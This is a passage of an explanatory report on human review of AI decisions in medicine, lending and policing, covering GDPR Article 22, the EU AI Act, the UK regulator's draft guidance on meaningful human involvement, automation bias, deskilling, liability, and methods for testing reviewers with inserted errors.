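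Reading only the scans that the AI marks should be a last resort, or a choice made after a local test. For the test, the programme could have specialists read a few thousand unmarked scans without seeing the AI output, and look up later diagnoses. If the specialists find almost nothing the AI missed, as in Yichang, their time is better used elsewhere. If they find most of the 10 patients in the screening example, the programme has to decide whether finding each one is worth about 1,100 readings.

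An emergency leaves no time for arbitration or a long explanation. A doctor checking an X-ray for a collapsed lung could give a quick answer first, then see an alert only if she found none and the AI marked the X-ray. The alert should lead to a test, such as the CT scan in the Turkish study, instead of straight to treatment. The scan can reveal a false alarm that a hurried doctor would struggle to reject. If the patient can't wait even for a scan, the doctor should act on her own examination of the patient and treat the AI's mark as one more sign. The hospital also has to limit false alerts, because each one takes up a scanner that another patient may need.

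When reviewers have weeks to decide, as with a disability claim or a contested loan, they have time for two independent opinions. A caseworker could read the file and write down a provisional decision with reasons before seeing the AI's score and the facts it used. If the caseworker and the AI disagree, a colleague who has seen neither opinion could assess the file from the beginning. That removes the pressure on the first caseworker to give in, and the colleague can't simply side with the software. The evidence for this arrangement is indirect, since most tests of specialists and AI involve decisions that take seconds or minutes. The arrangement also requires a second assessment for every disagreement, and an agency can manage 50 of these a month but perhaps not 5,000.

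## Giving reviewers authority, time and skill, and what the law requires

If a caseworker's manager expects her to agree with the AI's score on a disability claim, writing down her own view before seeing the score helps little. Her employer also decides how much time she has for each file, whether she learns where the software tends to fail, and what happens to her if she overrides it and is wrong. European and British law covers her authority and training in some detail but barely addresses her time or incentives.

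### Authority to change the outcome

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, such as refusing them a benefit or an online loan. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining automated decision-making*, lists three exceptions. An organisation may make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

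The EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2017 that require human involvement to be meaningful, "not a token review". Under these guidelines, a lender cannot avoid Article 22 by having an officer click "refuse" under every low score, even though a literal reading of "solely" would allow it.

The EU Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender had made the decision. The court ruled that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the judges reasoned, applicants would be unable to find out how they had been scored, because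 the agency could say that it had decided nothing and the lender didn't know how the agency had calculated the score.

The test under this ruling is how far the score determines the outcome, whoever signs the refusal. The court gave no figure for "strongly". In the SCHUFA case, a poor score led to refusal almost every time, and many lenders and employers rely on scores less than that. If a lender's officers refuse 98 of every 100 low scorers, a rate that high is weak evidence that they are careless, because they may be careful and the score accurate. But it may be fairly strong evidence that they rely on the score, so the lender would probably still need records of what else they considered.

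The largest recent penalty under Article 22 doesn't clarify how much human review is enough, because the Dutch authority found the decisions fully automated and so did not have to judge that question. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes a case that began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Between 2018 and 2022, Uber's software automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. Uber has stopped doing this and has appealed against the fine.

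Article 22 may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite it as a list of circumstances in which automated decisions are allowed. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, an organisation could then use the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. EDRi, a digital rights group that opposes the change, reports in *The Digital Omnibus* that an early compromise draft among the member states dropped it. The member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but any change also needs the European Parliament's agreement. The existing Article 22 applies until then.

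### The British tests of meaningful involvement

The UK has already loosened its rules. Since 5 February 2026, organisations there may generally make significant decisions by software alone if they give people information about the decision and the chance to comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. Tighter limits apply to decisions that use sensitive data such as health records. A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Police forces work under similar provisions in the *Data Protection Act 2018*, which also lets the government specify by regulation which kinds of involvement count as meaningful in police decisions.

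For everyone else, the best guide to the phrase is draft guidance from the data protection regulator. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), dated 31 March, gives five tests. The person reviewing the decision should:

- review it at a point where this can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to change the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
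- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The reviewer should meet these tests for every decision about a person. Spot-checks are not enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. The review must come before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of it. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count as involvement. By that standard, a Spanish police officer who answers VioGén's 35 questions takes part in the decision only by considering whether the resulting risk level is right.

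The tests would also distinguish between versions of the mammography program that look alike to a busy hospital. Suppose the program holds each all-clear letter for a day so that a radiologist can stop it. Under the draft, if the radiologist looked at only 50 of the 900 waiting letters, the other 850 women would have received solely automated results, even though the radiologist could have stopped their letters. The hospital would then have to meet the stricter conditions for health data.

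In one of the regulator's examples of meaningful involvement, an attendance system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the clocking-in data before issuing a warning. This is a rather easy case, because the manager can compare the flag with the recorded times. A manager who sees only that an applicant scored 31 out of 100 for "reliability" has nothing comparable to check. The regulator acknowledges in the draft that profiling is often hard for reviewers to explain or challenge.

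The guidance on AI and automated decisions was not yet final in November 2026. The Information Commission replaced the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) on 30 September, according to *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its report of 13 November, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still listed the guidance as forthcoming. The regulator also plans a statutory code of practice that will draw on the guidance.

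The five tests cover two of Sterz and colleagues' four conditions well, causal power and epistemic access, but leave out tiredness and motives. A reviewer with authority, training and access to the file could still be working towards a target that rewards agreeing with the AI.

### Authority in practice

Employers tend to describe their own reviews generously. ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, cites a government survey in which 84% of British organisations using AI said they checked its outputs. Two thirds said they did so significantly, and only 2% reported no oversight. Yet the regulator concluded from its own recruitment study that many employers were probably rejecting applicants by software alone. Both findings can be true, because the survey covered all kinds of AI, including uses that involve no decisions about people. But employers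 have a legal reason to call a tool "decision support", because the safeguards for automated decisions then don't apply.

Sometimes the people with doubts have no power over the outcome. The EDPS cites the algorithm that England's exam regulator used in 2020 to standardise school grades, which gave about 40% of students lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The regulator had set up an external advisory group, but the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

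Elsewhere, staff can overrule the system but seldom do. In 2017, police in Durham, England, began using a tool that classed suspects as at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision but frequently followed the tool. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) recommends that an organisation whose staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations treat the system as if it operated by itself. This is a sensible precaution because the organisation then has to check how accurate the tool would be if nobody corrected it.

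Even a little extra work can also discourage reviewers from using an official right to override, as the work of correcting labels did in the experiment with 2,784 people. An agency creates similar extra work if it requires a written reason for each override but not for agreeing. It could instead ask for a sentence of explanation in both cases, or in a random sample of each. Those sentences would also provide the record that the British draft calls for.

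### Competence under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for a reviewer's competence between the provider, which develops a high-risk system or sells it under its own name (Article 14), and the deployer, such as the hospital, bank or police force that uses it (Article 26).

| Subject | Provider must build (Article 14) | Deployer must arrange (Article 26) |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | A system whose abilities and limits the reviewer can understand, and whose output they can interpret | Reviewers with the necessary competence and training |
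| Disagreement | Ways to disregard, override or reverse an output, and to stop the system safely | Reviewers with the necessary authority and support |
| Automation bias | A system supplied so that reviewers can stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it | No separate duty, though training can cover it |
| Malfunctions | Ways for reviewers to detect and deal with anomalies | Monitoring, reports to the provider, and suspension of use if the system poses a risk |

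The division makes sense because the provider knows how it built and tested the software, while the deployer knows who will be on duty. It also creates a gap if each side relies on the other. The EDPS describes IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, some of them unsafe. The providers assumed that oncologists would catch the errors, but many oncologists lacked the time, tools or understanding of the system to challenge it. Article 14 requires a provider to identify oversight measures before the product goes on sale, including those it expects the deployer to carry out. A hospital can therefore ask for a list of these measures before it signs a contract and check whether it has the staff to carry them out.

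To address automation bias, the law requires only that reviewers be able to "remain aware" of their tendency to over-rely on the system, and a provider might try to satisfy this with a paragraph in the manual. Awareness alone did not fully prevent over-reliance among the physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, or among the participants whom Vicente and Matute warned about errors.

Telling reviewers about the software's particular weaknesses is likely to help more than warning them about automation bias in general. A radiologist who knows that the software misses faint tumours in dense breast tissue can look harder at those scans. If she knew only about automation bias, she wouldn't know which of her 9,415 unmarked scans to check more closely.

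The way a system explains its recommendations can also do harm. The EDPS cites a 2021 experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in short written cases. Their choices became significantly less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand. The clinicians could "interpret" the output in the everyday sense, and this may have made the mistake more convincing. Providers should test whether their explanations help when the recommendation is wrong, because nearly any explanation looks helpful when the recommendation is right.

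### Two people for a face match

Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as software that matches a face from a street camera to a watchlist. The deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive the rule as disproportionate in policing, migration, border control and asylum, the areas in which a false match can be most serious.

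How much protection the second person adds depends on how separate the two checks are. Suppose each officer wrongly confirms 20% of false matches. If their errors are independent, both will confirm only 4%. If the second officer can see that a colleague has already approved the match, or if both find the same blurred photograph persuasive, they will both confirm closer to 20%. A police force could hide the first officer's answer from the second and give both other evidence, such as where the person on the watchlist was that day.

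None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (EUR-Lex, 2026). According to the National Law Review, they will now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems such as credit software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Rijo (2026) adds in *Explaining Digital Omnibus* that the European Commission wanted to tie the dates to the availability of technical standards, but the European Parliament insisted on fixed ones. A bank buying credit software today already has to comply with Article 22 of the GDPR, but has about a year to prepare for Article 26 of the AI Act.

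### Skill over time

A specialist who is well trained when a hospital assigns her might be less capable three years later. Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay on industrial process control. Operators keep a skill by using it, but automation takes away the routine work they practise on and leaves them the unusual cases that designers could not automate, which require the most skill. In the passage the EDPS quotes, she adds that operators must also supervise a machine that their employer installed because it does the job better than they do.

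The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI at the end of 2021. The software highlights possible polyps on the video while the doctor examines the bowel. The researchers compared the adenoma detection rate in examinations done without AI during the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. This rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

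| Period and type of examination | Examinations | With an adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After AI arrived, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| After AI arrived, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). If the two groups of patients were otherwise alike, the doctors found adenomas in about one fewer patient for every 17 examined. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

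It is less certain whether the doctors lost skill. The researchers did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the result. The workload did change. The centres performed 1,382 of these examinations in the second period, 74% more than in the first, and hurried doctors may find fewer adenomas with or without AI. Trials have generally found that this kind of software raises detection, yet the last row of the table shows that the doctors found adenomas less often with AI than they had before it arrived. That suggests either that the later patients had fewer adenomas or that the doctors had become less thorough in all their examinations.

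Three months also seems a short time to lose an ability that took 2,000 procedures to build. The doctors may have kept the ability but stopped using it because they had become used to waiting for the software to highlight something. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who rely on AI may become less motivated and less focused when they work without it.

The right response depends on the explanation. A hospital can address lost skill with regular practice, lost attention with shorter lists or a change of routine, and a heavier workload with more staff. To tell the explanations apart, researchers could randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI for a year, with equal caseloads, and then have both groups examine patients unaided.

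A hospital can take precautions without waiting for that trial, because some workflows preserve practice with little added burden. If the software raises alerts only after the radiologist has cleared a scan, she still practises on every scan. If it defers uncertain scans to her, she practises on those, which are probably the most useful. If she sees the AI's reading first, she may never read unaided again unless the hospital sets aside sessions for it. New staff need the most attention, since someone who trained with the software from the first day has no earlier skill to preserve.

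### Time and workload

Neither the AI Act nor the GDPR sets a minimum time per case. Article 26 requires "necessary support" for reviewers, which presumably includes time. The British draft requires reviewers to "take into account" the data behind each decision, which a reviewer working at the pace of Cigna's doctors could not do. The EDPS advises organisations to match the time allowed to the judgment involved. It takes a moment to confirm that a photograph shows someone driving, but longer to judge whether it shows a driving offence.

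Even plenty of time per case may not keep reviewers alert, because people are bad at watching for things that rarely happen. Norman Mackworth showed this in the 1940s, in research prompted by radar operators who missed submarines. He had people watch a pointer move round a dial for two hours and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more jumps after the first half hour.

People also search differently when targets are rare, even if they aren't tired. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools among other objects, as airport staff look for weapons in luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. People who almost never find anything give up on each image sooner because it saves time, and they want more evidence before reporting a find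 because it prevents false alarms.

AI can make this worse by sorting the cases. In the screening example, the software marks most of the diseased scans, and the radiologist is alert when she reads those. Disease is about nine times rarer among the unmarked scans than among all the scans, so reading them is much duller than reading the unsorted scans. At 30 seconds each, the unmarked scans would take her 78 hours, and she would come across a diseased one about once every eight hours.

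Experienced readers may cope better than volunteers. Taylor-Phillips, Wallis and colleagues (2016) ran a trial with nearly 1.2 million women in the English breast screening programme. In one group, the two readers of each batch saw the mammograms in the same order. In the other, they saw them in opposite orders, so that the same woman's scan didn't come last for both. Cancer detection was practically the same in both groups. But these readers worked in batches of a few dozen, without an AI all-clear on most of the scans, so the trial supports short batches more than a day spent reading scans the AI hasn't flagged.

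Reviewing AI can be dull even when the workload is light. In *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. A chatbot helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and give feedback on its behaviour. The researchers attended weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave the tutors four questionnaires.

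The tutors found the demands manageable and felt free to work as they liked. They still called the task "boring", "tedious" and "like a chore", and one objected that it was "time-consuming for the wrong reasons", since a tutor's job was to help students. Their main complaint was that they couldn't tell whether their feedback changed anything. For the first two months it didn't, because the lecturer wanted to check its quality before using it. Only one tutor reported a growing sense of mastery between the fifth and ninth weeks.

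In the ninth week the researchers changed the interface and used the tutors' feedback to revise the chatbot's instructions. Tutors could now choose conversations by length, save them for later, share them with each other and message students directly. Their sense of mastery then rose in all but one case, and they particularly liked choosing conversations and comparing notes with colleagues. But they remained unsure whether their work mattered. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface can't resolve that doubt if reviewers never see the effect of their corrections.

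The eight tutors read anonymous chats after the event, which is very different from a radiologist's work with a patient waiting, and their mistakes do much less harm. But their complaint that they could not see results probably applies more widely, since the Joint Research Centre's professionals made a similar one. A monthly list showing reviewers which of their overrides proved right would give them some of the feedback the tutors lacked and help them learn where the software fails.

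Letting reviewers choose what they read, the most popular change, would be risky in a formal review. Tutors who choose the interesting conversations leave the dull ones unread, and in a benefits office a dull file may contain a wrongly refused claim. An organisation could let reviewers choose the order of their cases, but not which ones to skip.

### Why disagreeing can be the riskier choice

If a doctor overrides a correct AI output, it may be used as evidence against her in court. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports on simulated malpractice trials run by Michael Bernstein of Brown University and his colleagues, who published the results in *NEJM AI*. In one case, a radiologist missed a brain bleed and the patient suffered irreversible brain damage. In the other, a radiologist missed a lung cancer and the patient died. The mock jurors read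 different versions of what the AI had found.

When the AI had flagged the bleed, 72.9% of jurors sided with the patient, compared with 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the cancer, the figures were 78.7% and 63.5%. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, so jurors judged it more harshly because the software had disagreed. This is somewhat reasonable, since an alert gives a doctor a reason to look again. But an AI miss helped the radiologists little. Among jurors who heard nothing about AI, 56.3% sided with the patient over the bleed and 65.2% over the cancer, not much more than when the AI had missed it.

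Fewer jurors ruled against the doctor when they knew how often the AI was wrong. In the screening example, a radiologist who dismisses a mark is right about 85% of the time. A juror who hears only that the computer found the cancer and the doctor ignored it would probably not guess this. Hospitals that want radiologists to reject false alarms should therefore keep local figures on how often the software is wrong, so that a doctor's lawyer could use them years later.

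Written cases lack the expert witnesses and jury discussion of a real trial, and Bettelheim notes that there are few precedents. The scenarios also covered only missed diagnoses, so they don't show how jurors would treat a doctor who followed a wrong AI output and ordered a harmful treatment. Still, a doctor who believes the findings has a reason to order a scan for every mark. Bernstein worries about this kind of defensive medicine, and two of the radiologists in the aneurysm experiment described the same pressure.

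### Who should take the blame

These doctors are in what Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argues that as automation takes over more of the work, a person is left to supervise and to step in when something goes wrong. Investigators and the public still look for an individual who could have acted, and the supervisor is the nearest one. The supervisor takes the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

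One of Elish's cases is the Air France flight that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had little practice doing, with unreliable readings. They made serious errors, which were the subject of much of the public discussion. Elish argues that the automation helped create the conditions for their mistakes.

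In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was watching a television show on her phone. The EDPS notes that American investigators criticised both the driver's distraction and Uber's failure to ensure that she was supervising the car. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had behaved badly, but Uber had asked her to spend hours watching a car that usually drove itself, the kind of task at which Mackworth's volunteers failed.

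Doctors appear to be in a similar position. Bettelheim cites researchers at Johns Hopkins University who report that people consistently see physicians as more liable than AI vendors, health systems or regulators. The researchers think responsibility "unduly shifts" to doctors because doctors seem to control how the technology is used. In November 2026 the American Medical Association called for laws to protect clinicians from liability when AI products harm patients. It also wants AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations and performance.

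There is a good case for leaving at least some responsibility with the professional. The specialist is often the only person who has both the output and the patient in front of her, so she can prevent errors that nobody at the software company could know about. Broadly shielding her from liability for following the AI would give her less reason to check it and might increase automation bias. Patients also benefit from having one identifiable person who owes them an explanation. Otherwise the hospital can blame the vendor, the vendor can blame the hospital's settings, and the patient has to investigate both. Under malpractice law, doctors are normally liable only if they fail to take reasonable care, so a sensible override can turn out badly without making the doctor liable.

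That last point works only if courts consider the conditions in which the doctor was working, as Sterz and colleagues do in their account of moral responsibility. A radiologist who had five minutes, an earlier scan for comparison and good information about the software's errors should be held responsible for ignoring an obvious tumour. If the hospital gave her only 15 seconds, it should be held responsible for that time limit. If the vendor knew that its software missed a type of tumour and didn't disclose it, the vendor bears most of the responsibility for those misses.

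An employer can't change how a jury thinks, but it controls much of what reviewers fear day to day. It can promise not to discipline anyone for a reasoned override, and question careless agreement as readily as careless disagreement. It can also give doctors time to look twice. In further research, Bernstein and colleagues found that double-checking AI results could make jurors more likely to think a doctor had met the duty of care. Re-examining all 585 marks in the screening example would take about 20 hours if each took two minutes.

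## Testing whether the review works

A hospital can give its radiologists authority, time and training and still not know whether they catch the software's errors. It is most likely to know their acceptance rate, which can be the same for excellent and useless reviewers. For example, the 95% acceptance rate for the risk scores that VioGén gives police in Spain doesn't show how well officers review them.

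In the screening example, the AI is wrong about 505 of 10,000 scans. A perfect reviewer overrides only those 505 outputs, or about 5%, and accepts the other 95%. A reviewer who overrides 5% of outputs at random also accepts 95%, but they correct only about 25 errors and replace about 475 right answers with wrong ones.

| Reviewer | Outputs accepted | Wrong outputs corrected, of 505 | Right outputs spoiled, of 9,495 | Final accuracy |
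|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 100% | 0 | 0 | 95% |
| Overrides only the errors | 95% | 505 | 0 | 100% |
| Overrides 5% at random | 95% | 25 | 475 | 90% |
| Rejects every false alarm but finds no missed patient | 95% | 495 | 0 | 99.9% |

Giving reviewers a target for overrides could make an organisation's decisions worse. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, notes that European and British data protection guidance has treated very frequent agreement with the software as a sign that the software is really deciding, but also cites several experiments in which people's overrides tended to do more harm than good. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) warns that a high correction rate is not necessarily desirable, and recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures.

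An evaluator can tell the perfect reviewer from the random one by measuring the share of wrong outputs each overrides and the share of right outputs each keeps. The random reviewer scores 5% and 95%, and the perfect one scores 100% on both. The evaluator needs both figures, because someone who overrode everything would score 100% on the first. Right outputs are also so common that overriding even 1% of them creates 95 new errors, and the reviewer has to correct 19% of the wrong outputs to offset those.

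The reviewer in the last row overrides 98% of wrong outputs but finds none of the 10 patients the AI missed. A combined figure hides this failure because 495 of the 505 errors are false alarms. The evaluator has to report the two types of error separately, both overall and for each group of patients.

### Ability and readiness to override

A reviewer may start catching more errors without getting better at spotting them. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply signal detection theory, which researchers use to study how people pick out faint signals. The theory separates response bias, the readiness to report an error on a given amount of evidence, from the ability to tell wrong outputs from right ones.

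The usual measure of the ability is

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where *H* is the share of wrong outputs the reviewer overrides and *F* is the share of right outputs they override. The function *z* converts a share into standard deviations on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 5% becomes −1.64. Someone who overrides at random has the same *H* and *F*, which makes *d′* zero.

Suppose two radiologists each read the 9,415 scans that the AI left unmarked.

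| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B |
|---|---|---|
| Missed patients found, of 10 | 5 | 8 |
| Healthy people recalled, of 9,405 | 470 (5%) | 1,975 (21%) |
| *d′* | 1.64 | 1.65 |

Reviewers A and B are equally good at telling diseased scans from healthy ones. B recalls people more readily, and for each additional patient B finds, B also recalls about 500 more healthy people. A manager who tells A to be more suspicious of the software may get B's results and mistake them for an improvement in skill.

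Knowing whether reviewers are reluctant to override the AI or unable to judge when they should helps in choosing a remedy. Reluctance may come from a manager who discourages overrides or a form that takes ten minutes to fill in. If reviewers lack the ability, encouraging them will only produce more bad overrides. Gaube and colleagues break the problem down further: the reviewer may lack the relevant information, fail to notice it, or notice it and misread it. For example, a radiologist who misjudges the change since last year's scan needs training, but one who never had that scan needs to be given it.

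Signal detection also works for unfair outputs, but Langer and colleagues stress that someone first has to choose a standard of fairness. An employer has to decide what makes a candidate's score unfair before anyone can count how many unfair scores the hiring manager caught.

### Whether the AI changed anyone's mind

In *Under what influence*, Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues (2026) compare the reviewer's first judgment, the AI's answer and the final decision in each case to separate the AI's influence from coincidental agreement. Each of the three can be right or wrong, which gives eight patterns. For example, "right, wrong, wrong" means the reviewer gave up a correct answer, and "wrong, right, wrong" means the reviewer rejected a correct answer from the AI.

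One measure of automation bias compares the odds that a reviewer gives up a right answer when the AI wrongly contradicts it with the odds that the reviewer keeps it. If the AI wrongly contradicts a right answer in 50 of 1,000 cases and the reviewer gives way in 10 of them, the odds are 10 to 990 for giving way and 40 to 960 for standing firm, so the ratio is 0.24. A ratio above 1 would mean that the reviewer gave way more often than they stood firm. A second ratio, for "self-anchoring bias", compares keeping a wrong first answer with accepting the AI's correction. An influence index measures how much agreement with the AI rises once people have seen its answer, adjusted for chance.

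Campagner and colleagues applied these measures to four medical studies. Two of the studies had almost the same rate of agreement with the AI but differed in almost every other respect.

| | Knee MRI | Spinal X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Readers and cases | 12 radiologists, 120 scans | 7 orthopaedic doctors, 12 images |
| Final decisions that agreed with the AI | 71% | 72% |
| Automation bias ratio | 0.02 | 0.19 |
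| Self-anchoring ratio | 6.94 | 0.20 |
| Influence index | 0.00 | 0.27 |

The radiologists hardly used the AI, and mostly kept their own answer when they were wrong and the AI was right. The orthopaedic doctors often changed their answers, usually for the better, though 84 decisions are too few to give precise figures. The two groups would have looked identical if compared by acceptance rate.

These measures require a judgment made before the reviewer sees the AI's output, which many workflows never record. Asking for one during a test may also change how people behave, since cognitive forcing uses the same step. If radiologists normally see the AI's marks from the start, the hospital can instead have them read the test cases without the AI in a separate session some weeks apart. The results are then somewhat less precise, because people do not always give the same answer twice.

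### A test in six steps

In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast two ways of checking oversight under the EU's AI Act. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that somebody has told the reviewers about automation bias. An empirical test measures whether reviewers detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. The paper suggests that an auditor could start with the checklist and add a test if the results are unclear. That seems too lenient for specialist review, because every reviewer in the first table could pass the checklist.

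A hospital could run the test in this order:

1. Have the specialists read a set of past cases without AI.
2. Score the AI alone on the same cases.
3. Have the same specialists read the cases with the AI, at normal speed and in the workflow the hospital plans to use. Half of them should do this before their unaided reading, so that practice doesn't favour either condition.
4. Include enough wrong outputs to measure how often the specialists catch them.
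5. Once the AI is in routine use, compare decisions with what later happened to the patients.
6. Repeat the test after several months.

The first three steps measure the accuracy of unaided specialists, the AI alone and specialists assisted by the AI, which the two benchmarks require. Because the specialists and the AI judge the same cases, these steps also show how many errors the two share. The correct answers should come from biopsies or later diagnoses where possible, since old reports can contain the same biases as the AI.

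The fifth step can find kinds of errors that nobody thought to put in the test. The hospital can't limit this step to overrides, because the most dangerous errors are wrong all-clears that everyone accepted. Rechecking a random sample of all-clears doesn't help much when disease is rare. In the screening example, the hospital would find an average of about 0.5 missed patients in 500 unmarked scans. It therefore has to link its scans to later hospital records and wait for missed cases to appear there.

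### How many wrong outputs a test needs

If reviewers catch about half of the AI's errors, and the hospital wants to know the rate to within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, it needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.1^2} \approx 96$$

wrong outputs. The number of ordinary scans that contain 96 of them depends on the type of error.

| What the hospital wants to know | Relevant cases per 10,000 scans | Scans needed for 96 |
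|---|---|---|
| How many false alarms reviewers reject | 495 | 1,900 |
| How many correct marks they keep | 90 | 10,700 |
| How many missed patients they find | 10 | 96,000 |
| The same, for a group with a tenth of the patients | 1 | 960,000 |

Routine work supplies plenty of false alarms but few missed patients. A radiologist reading one scan every 30 seconds would take 800 hours to read the 96,000 scans needed to find 96 missed patients. Even 96 is a minimum, because a reviewer's answers tend to resemble one another, as do different people's answers about the same scan. Comparing two groups also requires more missed patients. With 96 in each group, the margin of error on the difference between their detection rates is about 14 percentage points.

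The practical way to test the review is to collect or create wrong AI outputs and insert them among the cases specialists review. A test set might contain 100 scans where the AI missed a finding, 100 where it raised a false alarm, 100 where it correctly marked a finding and 100 that it correctly cleared. At 30 seconds a scan, twelve radiologists could each read all 400 scans with and without AI in a combined total of about 80 hours.

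The test should preferably use real patients whose cancers the AI missed, gathered from several hospitals if necessary. A hospital could instead take cancers the AI found and erase its marks, but the AI finds these partly because they are easy to see. Reviewers would probably find them more easily than cancers the AI actually missed, so the test would overstate how well reviewers catch the AI's misses.

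Such a test set also contains far more disease than routine work does, which makes the diseased scans easier to find. Hiding the test cases among ordinary ones reduces this problem.

### Inserted errors at airports

Airports already run such tests on a large scale. Threat image projection adds stored X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs to the scans of 1% to 4% of passengers' bags as security officers screen them. An officer who suspects something presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was a projection. If it was, the officer inspects the bag again without it.

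*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), analysed about 1.2 million projections (fake threats inserted into X-ray images of bags) shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Officers who were one standard deviation better at spotting projections had nearly 50% higher odds of passing a covert test, so skill at spotting projections does help predict skill at finding real items. But officers spotted projections more often than they found the items in covert tests, so their projection scores probably overstate the share of real threats they catch.

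The airport's data also show how many inserts it takes to judge an individual. Reliability, on a scale from 0 to 1, is the share of the variation in officers' scores that reflects real differences between them. In the early years, reaching 0.7, enough for a first indication, took about 100 inserts per officer. If a low score has consequences such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Averaged over the whole period, reaching 0.8 took 214 inserts per officer in six months, and reaching 0.9 took 481. A radiologist who reads 10,000 scans a year and gets one insert per 100 would see only 100 inserts a year. A hospital should therefore use the results to judge its review process and be very cautious about using them to rank its radiologists.

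Several drawbacks would carry over to other fields:

- Inserts can look artificial. In an earlier airport study, officers thought about a third of the projected images looked unrealistic.
- People may learn to recognise them. Detection rose over the four years, but Buser and colleagues couldn't tell how much of this was skill and how much was familiarity with the stored images. As scores approached the maximum, they also became worse at distinguishing between officers.
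- The airport's system recorded missed threats but gave no usable count of false alarms, so an officer could have improved their score by becoming more suspicious of everything.
- When the system reports that a suspicious item is not a projection, officers may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

Inserting cases also changes the work being measured. Adding 96 missed patients to the 9,415 unmarked scans would raise the rate of disease in that group from one in 940 to about one in 90, which should make radiologists more alert. This is a benefit if the hospital inserts cases permanently, and it is one reason airports do so. If the hospital inserts them for only one month, the result will overstate how well radiologists do in the other eleven months.

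A hospital has to be more careful than an airport about where it places test errors. It should never hide a mark on a current patient's scan. It can add a complete old scan to the day's list, with the AI's wrong output attached, and reveal the test as soon as the radiologist has answered. This takes some reading time but doesn't put a patient at risk.

### Changes over months of use

A test in the first week cannot show what reviewers will do after six months. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in people's behaviour. They propose measuring four effects, which require four groups of reviewers. Suppose a hospital network gets these results in the sixth month:

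| Radiologists | Patients found in month six |
|---|---|
| Have never used the AI | 85% |
| Start using it in month six | 93% |
| Have used it since month one | 89% |
| Used it from month one and lose it in month six | 81% |

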